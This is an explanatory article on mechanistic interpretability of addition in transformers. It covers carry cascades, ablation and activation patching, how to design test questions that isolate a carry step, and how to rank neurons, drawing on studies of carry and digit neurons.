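# Using targeted test inputs to find which neurons a network uses for a computation, and where the method fails

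## Addition, carries and the parts of a transformer

A neural network that has learned to add must account for the 1 carried from the units column to the tens when it computes 27 + 58 = 85. To find which parts of the network do this, researchers write addition questions that need a carry, run the network on them and on similar questions that don't, and note which parts behave differently. They then switch those parts off, or overwrite their activity with activity from another question, and see which answers go wrong.

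This is a small part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does from its internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the difficulty of doing this to training, because people choose how a network learns but not what it learns. Nobody writes a carry rule into the network. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are correct, and somebody then has to look for whatever rule the weights implement.

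### The pieces of an addition

To add on paper, people sum the units, write down the last digit, carry a 1 if the sum is at least ten, and repeat in the next column to the left. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, broke this procedure into subtasks on the two digits in a column, D and D′. Base add is (D + D′) mod 10, the last digit of the column's sum before any incoming carry is added. Make carry is true when D + D′ is at least 10. Sum nine is true when D + D′ is exactly 9, in which case the column produces a carry only if it receives one. The column's answer digit is (base add + incoming carry) mod 10.

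Nine is the only awkward value. A column that sums to 8 or less cannot reach ten even with an extra 1, and a column that sums to 10 or more carries whatever arrives. Of the hundred possible pairs of digits, 45 fall in the low group, 45 in the high group, and 10 sum to nine. For those ten a yes-or-no answer to "does this column carry?" does not exist until the column to the right has an answer. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, therefore give each column a three-way label: it carries, it does not carry, or it is undecided. (The units column is never undecided, since nothing can arrive there.)

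The sum 445 + 555 shows all of this at work:

| Column | Digits | Base add | Label | Carry in | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 5 | 0 | carries | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 | 9 | undecided | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 | 9 | undecided | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | – | – | 1 | 1 | – |

The sum of 445 and 555 is 1000. If the first number is 444 instead, the units column sums to nine, there is no carry, and the answer is 999. Changing one units digit changes every digit of the answer. A carry that travels through columns summing to nine is called a cascade.

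Quirke and colleagues also give a rule for settling the undecided columns without working from the right. If a column is undecided, the rule looks at the next column to the right, and continues until it reaches a definite label. In 445 + 555, the labels from hundreds to units are "undecided", "undecided" and "carries", so the hundreds column carries.

### The parts of a transformer

The networks in question are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens. In the small addition models each digit and each sign is one token, so "445+555=" makes eight of them. (Some language models pack three digits into a token, which changes what has to happen at each step.)

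At every token position the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it, first the output of its attention heads and then the output of a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Apart from some rescaling between steps, the final stream is the starting representation plus everything the layers added. This is a major reason it makes sense to ask what a single part of the network contributes.

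At each position, an attention head assigns weights to the positions it can attend to and adds in a mixture of their information. Quirke and Barez point out that heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. In "445+555=", the two hundreds digits are four tokens apart, so the model can combine them only by using a head. It also needs heads to move a carry from the units to the thousands.

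The MLP works on each token position separately. It computes W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the residual stream at that position, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are fixed offsets, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron is one entry of σ(W₁h + b₁). It takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, adds an offset, and applies σ to get a single activation value at each token. When the neuron is active, it adds the matching column of W₂, scaled by its activation, to the stream. A component is any part of the network that one can test, whether a single neuron, an attention head, or the whole MLP layer at one token position.

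### Why the first digit is the hard one

A transformer produces its answer one token at a time, from left to right, and predicts each token from the stream at the position just before it. At the "=" in "445+555=", it has to produce the leading 1, which a person adding by hand would write last. That digit depends on the units column, and the last of the units digits arrived only one token earlier. The network has not yet written any digits it could work from, so it has to resolve the whole cascade of carries within a fixed number of layers.

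Looking one column ahead is not enough to get every carry right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, use the example 147 + 255 = 402. The hundreds digits give 1 + 2 = 3 and the tens digits give 4 + 5 = 9, so the first digit of the answer could be 3 or 4, depending on whether the units carry. They do, because 7 + 5 = 12. The two language models they tested with single-digit tokens, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, struggled with the first digit when the tens column summed to nine and mostly succeeded when the tens column alone determined it. The one-layer model of Quirke and Barez also fails on cascades such as 445 + 555. More layers and better data can fix this. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models, nearly all with two or more layers, on data with extra cascades, and 29 of them made fewer than ten errors in a million questions.

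Addition is a good test bed because it is easy to state and we know where its hard case lies. A program can check any answer. At least one exact algorithm is known, so a proposed account of how the network works can be compared with it. Most tasks lack such a standard, and an account that looks plausible may be an artefact. Memorisation is unlikely to explain success, since there are ten billion five-digit addition questions and Quirke and Barez trained on 1.8 million of them.

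A network may add correctly using a different algorithm from the one we expect, as the title of *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) suggests. If so, a researcher searching for the part that computes the carry could be looking for something that doesn't exist.

### Switching parts off and swapping their activity

Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative to see how the network's answers change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activation is 3.0 on 27 + 58 and averages 1.2 over a large mixed set of questions. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to 1.2, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another question, say 0.1 on 41 + 36. If the network now answers 75 instead of 85, the ablation has removed the carry and left the rest of the sum intact.

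Zero is the simplest replacement value, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that it is usually unlike anything the network meets in normal operation, so an error may only mean that later layers received an unusual input. An average can also be a value the neuron never takes, such as 1.2 for a neuron that is always near 0 or near 3. Resampling avoids this problem because it uses only values that actually occurred.

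*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference questions. If the mean is taken over questions that all need a carry, the replacement value may still signal a carry, and the ablation would then break nothing, however important the neuron is.

Activation patching tests a more specific prediction. Researchers run the network on 27 + 58 and save the neuron's activation at some token. They then run it on 27 + 51, whose answer is 78, but replace the neuron's activation at that token with the saved value. If this value determines whether the network adds a carried 1 to the tens column, the answer should become 88. Researchers usually calculate the effect as M(original run) − M(patched run), where M is some measure of the output, often the gap between the network's scores for two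 candidate answers.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give an example from ordinary language. The experimenter saves activations from a run on "The Louvre is in", inserts them into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the output moves from Rome towards Paris. This will identify components that deal with the landmark but not those that deal with English grammar, since the grammar is the same in both prompts.

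The terminology is inconsistent. Heimersheim and Nanda count resample ablation as a form of patching, and mechanically it is the same operation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. The useful difference is that ablation tests for damage, while patching tests for a particular new answer, predicted from the chosen source question.

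### Mostly heads and layers, so far

Much of the published work on carries studies components larger than a single neuron. Quirke and Barez ablated attention heads and token positions. They suppose that the MLP combines the heads' results by storing 60 cases (two states from one head, three from another and ten from the last), but say they have not shown this experimentally. In later work by Quirke and colleagues, each "node" is an attention head or MLP layer at one token position, and one of their five-digit models has 152 nodes. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) likewise assigns base add and the use of a carry to different heads.

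Attention patterns are easy to inspect, which is part of their appeal. In the two-digit addition models of *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), the version with sparse attention first attends to the digits it has to add and then, in the next layer, to the carry when there is one. The ordinary version also adds correctly, but its attention is spread out and shows no such clear pattern. Findings about a whole MLP layer are also limited, because the layer may matter for carries even if most of its neurons have nothing to do with them.

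*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) studies carrying at the level of neurons. In a two-layer model for three-digit sums, ablating about 86 neurons in the last MLP stopped the model from carrying at all but left sums without a carry largely unaffected. Other neuron-level studies examine addition as a whole. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in one MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B. With every other neuron in that layer set to zero, accuracy on addition fell only from 95% to 86%. This is good evidence about where addition happens in that layer, but it does not show which neurons handle the carry.

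### Responding, representing and being used

Suppose a neuron is more active on 27 + 58 than on 27 + 51, and the same holds over thousands of similar pairs. Someone who calls it a carry neuron could be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the neuron responds to carries, meaning that its average activation differs between questions with a carry and questions without. A separate claim is that its activation contains information about carries, so that someone who saw only the activation could tell whether there was a carry more accurately than by guessing. Researchers often test this second claim by training a probe, a simple classifier, on activations. The second claim can be true when the first is false. For example, if a neuron's activation is near 0 or near 2 about equally often on carry questions, and near 1 on all others, its average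 is about the same for both groups, but its value still indicates whether there was a carry.

Neither claim shows that the network uses the neuron to compute carries. One principle in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is that information can be present in a network without playing any part in its behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found an example of this, and of the reverse, in image models that count objects. At the last layer, probes could read the count from the tokens that depict the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. The reverse occurred at the middle layers, where patching them flipped the answer although probes recovered little.

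Evidence of use therefore has to come from an intervention. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, studied a small transformer that multiplies four-digit numbers, where carries can be as large as 30. They found that the residual stream just before an answer digit forms a ring, ordered by the size of the incoming carry. They treated this as a correlation, so they then patched the stream between questions with the same or nearly the same column sum. For one middle column, with the last layer still able to act on the patched stream, 84% of the patched answers changed to the digit that the other question's carry implied, so the network does use what is stored there. But the test cannot distinguish the carry from the column's total including the carry, and they note that it shows where the carry is held, not how the network computes it.

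It is also difficult to say what a neuron computes, because parts that make a carry, pass it along or add it to a digit all matter for carrying. Hu and colleagues describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. To tell which role a neuron has, one has to work out how silencing it would change the answer in each case. For example, if a network really does add 445 + 555 column by column, silencing a neuron that makes the carry out of the units column should turn 1000 into 990, because the later columns then don't carry either. If the neuron only adds the arriving 1 to the tens digit, the later carries still happen and the answer should be 1090.

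## Writing inputs that need one step and not another

To tell a neuron that makes a carry from one that only adds it, a researcher needs some questions on which the two steps lead to different answers, such as 445 + 555, and others that require neither step. An input class is a set of questions that need the same step. A carry-forcing input is a question in which a chosen column's digits sum to 10 or more, and a sum-nine input is one in which they sum to exactly 9. Both are easy to write because the digits determine every step of the schoolbook method. It is harder to write two questions that differ only in whether they need a particular step.

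### How rare the hard cases are

When a column's two digits are random, their sum is below nine 45% of the time, exactly nine 10% of the time and above nine 45% of the time. The two 45% shares are equal because replacing each digit d with 9 − d turns a sum of s into 18 − s, which matches every pair below nine with a pair above it. In base b, b of the b² pairs sum to b − 1 and half of the rest carry, so the probability of a carry is (b − 1)/(2b). Alon (2012) states the same formula for random digits in *Minimizing the number of carries in addition*.

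Single carries are therefore common, but cascades are rare. Suppose a carry has to pass through three chosen columns. The column to their right must produce a carry, which has probability 0.45, and each of the three must sum to nine, which has probability 0.1. If the digits are independent, the probability of this cascade is 0.45 × 0.1³ = 0.00045, so about 64% of tests with 1,000 random questions contain none. If a neuron matters only for these cascades, removing it will usually leave the score on a random test unchanged, and a researcher will wrongly rule it out.

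In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) trained small masked diffusion models, which fill in the blanked-out digits of an answer in any order, to add 32-digit numbers. They tested the models on 10,000 random additions and on separate sets of 500 with runs of at least 4, 12, 20, 24 or 28 columns whose digits sum to nine. One model, whose training gave extra weight to digits that were already easy for it, got 99.9% of the random additions right, but 91.4% of those with runs of at least 4 and only 2.6% of those with runs of at least 28. Fewer than one in 10²⁷ random additions contains a run that long, so no random test would have exposed the failure.

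These frequencies are easy to get wrong. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) grades five-digit questions from S0, which need only base addition, to S5, where a carry runs through four columns that each sum to nine. It gives S5 a frequency of about 2%, but that is roughly 0.45⁵, the chance that all five columns carry on their own. The paper's example of a cascade, 11111 + 88889, belongs to a class with probability 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or 0.0045%. The paper's figure for the deepest ten-digit cascades, about 3 in 10,000, likewise matches 0.45¹⁰, but the correct value is 0.45 in a billion.

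A wrong frequency can also change what a result means. Baeumel and colleagues predicted how often a model would get the first digit right if it looked only one column ahead and guessed whenever that column summed to nine. Only one of the 19 possible column sums forces a guess, so they predicted 97.4% and judged that this matched their models almost exactly. But the sums are not equally likely. Nine comes up in 10% of columns, so the prediction should be about 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. Without a worked example in the prompt, Mistral-7B scored 94.6%, close to the corrected value, but Gemma-7B scored 97.1%. If Gemma made no mistakes when the column had another sum, it was right about 70% of the time when the sum was nine, compared with 50% for guessing.

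### Four questions

Here is a small set of questions that share the first number, 234:

| Question | Units sum | Tens sum | Carry into tens | Carry into hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 234 + 512 = 746 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 234 + 518 = 752 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 234 + 561 = 795 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 234 + 568 = 802 | 12 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

234 + 518 needs a carry from the units column to the tens column, where it stops, while 234 + 512 needs no carry. The questions differ in only one digit, but that digit also changes the units sum from 6 to 12 and the last digit of the answer from 6 to 2. A neuron that responds to a number ending in 8, to large units sums, or to answers ending in 2 would separate these questions as well as a carry neuron.

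The tens digits sum to nine in both 234 + 568 and 234 + 561, but only 234 + 568 has a carry into the tens column. This pair tests the whole cascade rather than a single step, because in 234 + 568 the network has to make a carry in the units, pass it through the tens and add it in the hundreds. All three digits of the answer differ between the two sums.

A better pair for the passing-on step is 234 + 568 and 234 + 518. The units columns are identical, so the same carry reaches the tens column in both sums, but only in 234 + 568 does the tens column pass a carry on to the hundreds. The drawback is that the sums also differ in one tens digit, which is 6 in the first and 1 in the second.

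Neither 234 + 512 nor 234 + 561 has a carry, so comparing them shows how a component responds to a sum-nine column as such. They differ in two digits, which is one more than necessary. If we use 234 + 562 = 796 instead, the second numbers are 512, 518, 562 and 568, and the four questions form a square in which the last digit is 2 or 8 and the middle digit is 1 or 6. Writing A(x) for a neuron's activation when the second number is x, one can then calculate

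[A(568) − A(562)] − [A(518) − A(512)].

For a neuron that only detects a final 8, the two brackets are equal and the result is zero. For a neuron with activation 1 when a carry leaves the tens column and 0 otherwise, the result is 1. But the result is also 1 for a neuron that responds to a zero in the answer, because 802 is the only one of the four answers that contains a zero.

No choice of pair can fully remove this problem. The carry into the tens is 1 exactly when the units digits sum to at least ten, so it cannot change unless the digits do. Researchers can only choose which other change to accept. Moving from 4 + 5 to 4 + 6 changes the sum by only 1, but the answer digit goes from 9 to 0. Moving from 4 + 1 to 7 + 8 keeps the answer digit at 5 but changes both digits of the question.

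A matched control is a comparison question that differs from the test question as little as possible except in the step under study. How closely the two can match depends partly on how the network splits numbers into tokens. If each digit is a token, 561 and 568 share two of their three tokens. Llama-3-8B, which Baeumel and colleagues also tested, encodes each number as a single token, so the two share none.

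The usual remedy is to use many pairs with varied digits, so that accidental differences such as the zero in 802 average out. But some differences remain however many pairs are used. The digits in a column that carries sum to 12.7 on average, and the digits in one that doesn't sum to 6.0, so a neuron that tracks the size of the sum will still look like a carry neuron.

Baeumel and colleagues used much the same design on a larger scale, with five sets of 100 three-digit questions. In three of the sets, the tens column alone determines whether there is a carry into the hundreds, as in 231 + 124, 236 + 125 and 252 + 163. In the other two, the tens digits sum to nine, either with a carry from the units (246 + 155) or without one (256 + 142). Mistral and Gemma's difficulty with sum-nine columns showed up in both of these sets, even though 256 + 142 has no carry anywhere. A test set with only "carry"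 and "no carry" questions would have made this harder to see.

Questions should also include cases where a shortcut and the real step give different answers. Another of Kim and No's models often filled in the digit just above a run of sum-nine columns before any digit in the run. In all 751 such cases, its answer fitted a simple rule: assume a carry arrives if that digit's own column sums to 10 or more, and assume none arrives if it sums to 8 or less. The rule has no basis in arithmetic, but it happened to give the right carry in 441 cases, and the model answered those correctly and the other 310 incorrectly. If the test set had contained only runs where the rule works, the model would have appeared to follow the carry perfectly.

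### The hand-written question set

For their one-layer model of five-digit addition, Quirke and Barez wrote more than 100 questions by hand and kept them out of the training data. They labelled each with the hardest step it needs, and covered every answer digit at which that step can occur. These are some of their examples:

| Label | Question | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Base add | 888 + 11111 = 11999 | no carry |
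| Use carry | 35000 + 35000 = 70000 | one carry |
| Use carry | 15020 + 45091 = 60111 | two separate carries |
| Simple sum nine | 25 + 79 = 104 | a carry passes through one column |
| Simple sum nine | 41127 + 10880 = 52007 | a carry passes through one column |
| Cascading sum nine | 123 + 877 = 1000 | a carry passes through two columns |
| Cascading sum nine | 81818 + 18182 = 100000 | a carry passes through four columns |

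They added 64 random questions and ran the whole set while switching off the attention heads at one token position at a time.

Writing questions by hand guarantees that the rare classes appear. The 64 random questions alone would contain about one cascade through two or more columns. But people choose tidy numbers, so the handwritten examples are full of zeros and repeated digits. One of them, 35000 + 35000, adds a number to itself, which is very unusual in random data. A component could respond to any of these patterns.

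The first example in the table, 888 + 11111, has a different problem. The label "base add" is correct in that no carry occurs, but the units, tens and hundreds columns all sum to nine. A network that sorts columns into "carries", "does not carry" and "undecided" therefore has three undecided columns to resolve, as many as in some of the cascades. If the network gets this question wrong when a component is switched off, a reader relying on the label would suspect a fault in base addition, when the fault may lie in the handling of nines.

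### Forcing columns to sum to nine

Later work generates the rare cases automatically. An older method, described in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), draws three-digit sums and rejects some until there are equal numbers with 0, 1, 2 and 3 carries. A model trained on this data was about equally accurate on all four groups, at 97.6% to 99.0%. This is weak evidence about cascades, because most questions with three carries have columns that carry on their own. A carry from the units passes through two sum-nine columns in only about 3% of these questions.

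Quirke and colleagues target the nines directly with a generator that picks one of the two numbers and changes a random subset of its digits so that those columns sum to nine. Starting from 31742 + 20586, for example, it might change the hundreds and tens digits of the second number to get 31742 + 20256 = 51998. Whether a carry enters these columns is left to chance. Here the units sum to 8, so no carry arrives, but a 9 in the units of the second number would produce one and make the answer 52001. The method therefore produces sum-nine columns with and without an incoming carry in roughly equal numbers, which is convenient for comparing the two cases.

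If the generator forces three chosen columns to sum to nine, the share of questions in which a carry passes through all three rises from 0.045% to about 45%. Quirke and colleagues enriched 60% of their training data with rare cases, including some for subtraction, and left the rest random. Quirke and Barez had already enriched their training data, and report a mix of 61% base add, 33% carry and 6% sum nine. These figures probably describe single answer digits, not whole questions, since only about 5% of random five-digit questions (0.55⁵) have no carry.

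Enriching the training data, unlike enriching the test data, changes the network itself. Quirke and colleagues found that extra cascades made training faster but did not lower the final loss of a one-layer model. Lowering it required a second layer. A network trained with extra cascades may have a component for handling long cascades that a network trained only on random sums lacks.

Enriching the test questions with rare cases changes what a failure percentage means. When Quirke and colleagues remove a node, they record the share of enriched questions that then fail, and a low share indicates that the node is needed only in rare cases. Suppose a component is essential for cascades through three particular columns and for nothing else. Removing it would break 0.045% of random questions but about 45% of questions with those columns forced to sum to nine. Neither percentage means much without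 knowing the mix of questions, so it is better to report failures separately for each class.

### Classes inside classes

Quirke and Barez use nested labels. To answer a carry question, a network must also do base addition. To answer a sum-nine question, it must do base addition, use a carry and pass a carry on. If the network gets 234 + 568 wrong after a researcher removes a component, any of these steps may have broken.

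As with 445 + 555, the wrong answer narrows down which step failed but does not identify it. An answer of 792 could mean that the units column did not make the carry or that the tens column did not use it, and 702 is ambiguous in the same way between the tens and hundreds columns.

Results on the simpler classes help more. If the network still solves 234 + 512, 234 + 518 and 234 + 561 without the component and fails only on 234 + 568, the component probably contributes to the passing-on step. Quirke and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole networks by labelling each node with the simplest grade of question, from S0 to S5, that removing it affects.

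The procedure gives a node that does two jobs only the label of the simpler one. If a node contributes to both base addition and carrying, removing it breaks even questions without a carry. The procedure therefore labels it S0, and the failures on carry questions look like a side effect. The node's role in carrying stays hidden unless someone finds a way to disrupt it separately.

### What the questions take for granted

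By this point a researcher has not yet measured a single activation, but the questions already contain assumptions about the network.

One assumption is that the network performs the step being tested. The one-layer model of Quirke and Barez combines each column with only the two columns to its right, so it has no part that carries the 1 through four columns in 81818 + 18182. Comparing cascade questions with simpler ones will still turn up components that behave differently, because the digits are different.

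The classes also have to match the distinctions the network makes. There is fairly good evidence that small addition models distinguish column sums of 8 or less, 9, and 10 or more. Kruthoff sorts three-digit sums into five classes and counts a column summing to 9 as an ordinary non-carrying column when no carry comes in, but the first-layer activations of the two-layer model separate sums of 9 from the rest. In a five-digit model, Quirke and colleagues found nine combinations of node and answer digit for which the activations formed a separate cluster for each of the three ranges. These networks learned only arithmetic, so the division may not hold in a language model that learned to add from text.

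The assumption most likely to fail is that the classes differ only in the chosen step. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested three training stages of the language model Olmo-3-7B on numbers of two, four and six digits. For each length there were 16 questions with no carry, 16 with one isolated carry, 16 with a carry running through every column (full chains), 16 "distractors" whose digits suggest carries but form no long chain, and 64 random questions. At all three stages, the full chains were the easiest class, with accuracies of 96.8% to 100%, and the distractors were the hardest, at 65.6% to 73.8%, which is the opposite of what we would expect if longer chains made questions harder.

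Carry chains built to span every column may be too regular. One of the four-digit questions was 9999 + 1, the only one of that length that Dalton found word for word in the model's public post-training data. A component that is more active on the chain questions could be passing a carry along or responding to a familiar string of nines.

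## Ranking neurons by how their activity differs

The simplest way to search for carry neurons is to record every neuron's activation at a chosen token, score each neuron by how much its activations differ between the two classes of questions, and select those that score above a threshold to ablate or swap.

The score is useful because ablating every neuron individually is rarely practical in a language model. The models in the main experiments of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons each. One neuron's effect can also be too small to measure. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), ablating 100 neurons together had a positive effect for 90% of the 50 groups tested, but the individual effects of the neurons in each group added up to a negative number for all 50. A score that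 is quick to compute at least reduces the number of neurons to test by ablation.

### Three scores

The most obvious score is the difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the neuron's average activation on carry questions and μ₀ is its average on the others.

The Fisher score compares the variation between classes with the variation inside them:

F = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c²

Here n_c is the number of questions in class c, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on that class, and μ is the mean activation over all questions. The formula works for any number of classes.

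AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the neuron is more active on a randomly chosen carry question than on a randomly chosen question without a carry, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that ranking questions by the neuron's activation does not help separate the two classes. A value near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the neuron is then reliably less active on carry questions.

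Here are three invented neurons, each with activations on four carry questions and four others:

| Neuron | Carry | No carry | Difference of means | Fisher score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 2.0, 2.0, 2.2 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.0 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 0.17 | 0.625 |
| C | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

For neuron A, the two class means are 2 and 1 and the overall mean is 1.5, so the numerator of the Fisher score is 8 × 0.5² = 2. The variance within each class is 0.02, so the denominator is 8 × 0.02 = 0.16, and the score is 2 / 0.16 = 12.5.

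The difference of means ranks B first because of a single large activation, on the fourth carry question, while the Fisher score and AUROC rank A first. That may not be an improvement if the fourth question is the only cascade in the set, because B may be a neuron that works only on cascades, and these two scores rank it lower for being specialised. Scoring the cascades as a separate class would raise B's rank again.

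Neuron C comes last on all three scores; its values are informative, but its averages match. The Fisher score could still detect it with finer classes, for instance if C is 0 when the column sums to between 10 and 13 and 2 when the sum is higher.

The difference of means also has the weakness of depending on an arbitrary scale. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and offset while halving its outgoing weights leaves every answer unchanged. But it doubles the neuron's activations, and therefore its difference of means. The Fisher score and AUROC stay the same.

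### Kruthoff's carry neurons

Kruthoff applied the crudest version of the procedure, which uses only the direction of the difference. The main model has two layers with 128 neurons in each MLP, and was trained on 30% of the 500,500 three-digit additions with answers below 1000. Each question ends in three "=" tokens, and the model produces all three answer digits at once, one at each token.

Because the answers stay below 1000, the hundreds column never carries, which leaves five input classes:

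| Class | Example | Answer without the carried 1s |
|---|---|---|
| No carry | 234 + 512 = 746 | 746 |
| Tens column carries | 234 + 581 = 815 | 715 |
| Units column carries | 234 + 518 = 752 | 742 |
| Both carry | 234 + 588 = 822 | 712 |
| Units carry, tens sum to nine | 234 + 568 = 802 | 792 |

Kruthoff first ablated whole components by setting their output to zero, and measured accuracy separately for each class and each answer digit. To identify the type of error, Kruthoff also calculated a "corrected accuracy" by checking the model's digit again after adding 1 for sums with a carry, or subtracting 1 for sums without one. When only the units column carried, ablating the last MLP reduced accuracy on the tens digit to 10%, but the corrected accuracy was 90%. The model had done the rest of the addition and left out the carried 1. This is much better evidence than a fall in accuracy alone,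 because general damage would produce many different wrong digits.

Without one attention head in the second layer, the model still added a 1 wherever one was due, but it often added a 1 where none was due. On sums with no carry, the tens digit was right 31% of the time and one too high the other 69%. These figures are averages over six training runs, whose results varied widely. Kruthoff calls this head the decision head and concludes that it helps determine where a carry belongs, while the last MLP does the adding.

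To find which neurons in that MLP matter, Kruthoff took those with a higher activation on a carry class than on the no-carry class. In the main model, this gave the set of about 86 neurons whose ablation stops the model from carrying. The corrected accuracy on the wrong digits was 100%, so each wrong digit lacked only the carried 1. Kruthoff also found that the main axis of variation in the MLP's incoming weights separates neurons that are active when a carry is due from neurons that are active when it isn't.

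It is a very clean result, but 86 neurons are two thirds of the layer. The proportion is similar in the other models to which Kruthoff applied the rule:

| Model | Neurons in last MLP | Selected (approx.) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 128 | 86 | 67% |
| Trained on 10% of the sums | 128 | 64 | 50% |
| Wider MLP | 512 | 282 | 55% |
| Widest MLP | 1,024 | 650 | 63% |
| Writes its answer left to right | 128 | 92 | 72% |
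| Four-digit sums | 128 | 94 | 73% |

When the layer is eight times as wide, the set is nearly eight times as large. Perhaps training spreads the computation over whatever neurons are available, but the rule might also select about this share of any layer, since it sets no minimum difference. If a neuron's average activations on the five classes came in random order, the no-carry average would be the highest one time in five. So 80% of neurons would pass if the rule requires a higher average on at least one carry class, as Kruthoff's wording suggests, and 20% would pass if it requires a higher average on all four.

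Kruthoff reports no test with random sets of the same size, and this omission matters a great deal in some of these models. In the four-digit model, ablating all 128 neurons of the last MLP makes every digit that needs a carry wrong by exactly 1, which is the effect one would hope to see from ablating the 94. This is good evidence that the layer as a whole handles the carry, so ablating the 94 reveals little about whether the other 34 do the same work or none.

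The widest model offers better support for the selection. In most of its runs, ablating the entire last MLP reduced accuracy on all kinds of sums, so the layer does more than carrying. Kruthoff still picked out about 650 neurons that matter for carries. In the 512-neuron model, ablating the selected set of about 282 neurons left all sums without a carry correct. When both columns carried, the tens digit was right in 23% of cases and one too low in 67%, and the remaining 10% involved some other mistake.

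Even a perfect result of this kind doesn't show whether the neurons compute the carry or only add it, because the ablation affects all three answer digits at once. Kruthoff argues that they only add it, based on how the residual stream changes across the MLP. Just before the MLP, the stream already separates sums that need a carry at a given digit from sums that don't. After the MLP, it groups the sums by their answer digit instead.

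### Digit neurons in language models

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) applied the Fisher score to much larger networks to find out whether language models have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. Their main models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, encode a three-digit number as one token, so they must produce all three digits in a single step.

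To select the neurons, they used 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers in which no column carries. For each digit position, they grouped the additions into classes by the pair of digits being added there. For the tens position, 347 + 231 and 142 + 635 belong to the same class because both have tens digits 4 and 3. A neuron scores high for the tens if its activation is similar whenever the tens digits are the same and changes when they change. They searched only the layers after the point where information about both numbers has reached the last token, and tried seven thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0.

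At the best thresholds for addition in Llama 3 8B, an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer, or about 8,600, belonged to one of the three digit sets. The sets had little overlap, and at thresholds of 0.7 or more they shared less than 2% of their neurons.

To check that the model uses these neurons, Baeumel and colleagues swapped their activations between questions. Take 123 + 456 = 579 and 123 + 562 = 685. If they run the model on the first question but give the units set its activations from the second, the answer should become 575, with the last digit from 685 and the rest from 579. They counted how often the model's answer changed to exactly this mixture in 200 pairs:

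| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These are high rates for such a specific prediction. Swapping the hundreds set in Llama 3 8B raised the average probability of the predicted answer from 0.23% to 45.79%. This experiment also lacked a test with random neurons, but the sets for the three digits partly serve as controls for one another. A swap that merely disturbed the model would not be expected to change the units digit with one set and the hundreds digit with another.

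The swaps were less precise than the flip rates alone suggest. When the units set in Llama 3 8B changed, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability. The predicted answer gained 31, and the six other ways of mixing digits from the two answers together gained 18, mostly because the tens digit changed too. The remaining 30 points went to answers that didn't mix the two. The flip rates are also the best of seven thresholds, apparently chosen on the same pairs. When the first number varied and the second was held fixed, the best thresholds for tens and hundreds were different, and the rates for Llama 3 8B were 42.5%, 38.5% and 58.5%.

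The results differed for Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time. Its hundreds set contained 70% to 90% of the neurons in a layer, and it had no units set. This makes sense if the network computes the digit it has to write next and computes the units later. But swapping such a large hundreds set replaces most of the MLP, and Baeumel and colleagues themselves call that test somewhat trivial.

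### The carry that stayed behind

None of these questions contained a carry, so Baeumel and colleagues ran a follow-up on Llama 3 8B. While the model computed 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the units set's activations with those from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units digits, 7 and 5, produce a carry. The answer should be 582 if the units set held both the digit and the carry, or 572 if it held only the digit.

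The probability of 572 rose the most, and that of 582 rose much less. Activations for a tens column that carries likewise changed the tens digit but had little effect on the hundreds digit. The researchers interpret this to mean that the digit sets work largely independently, and that the model probably determines and processes carries by separate mechanisms.

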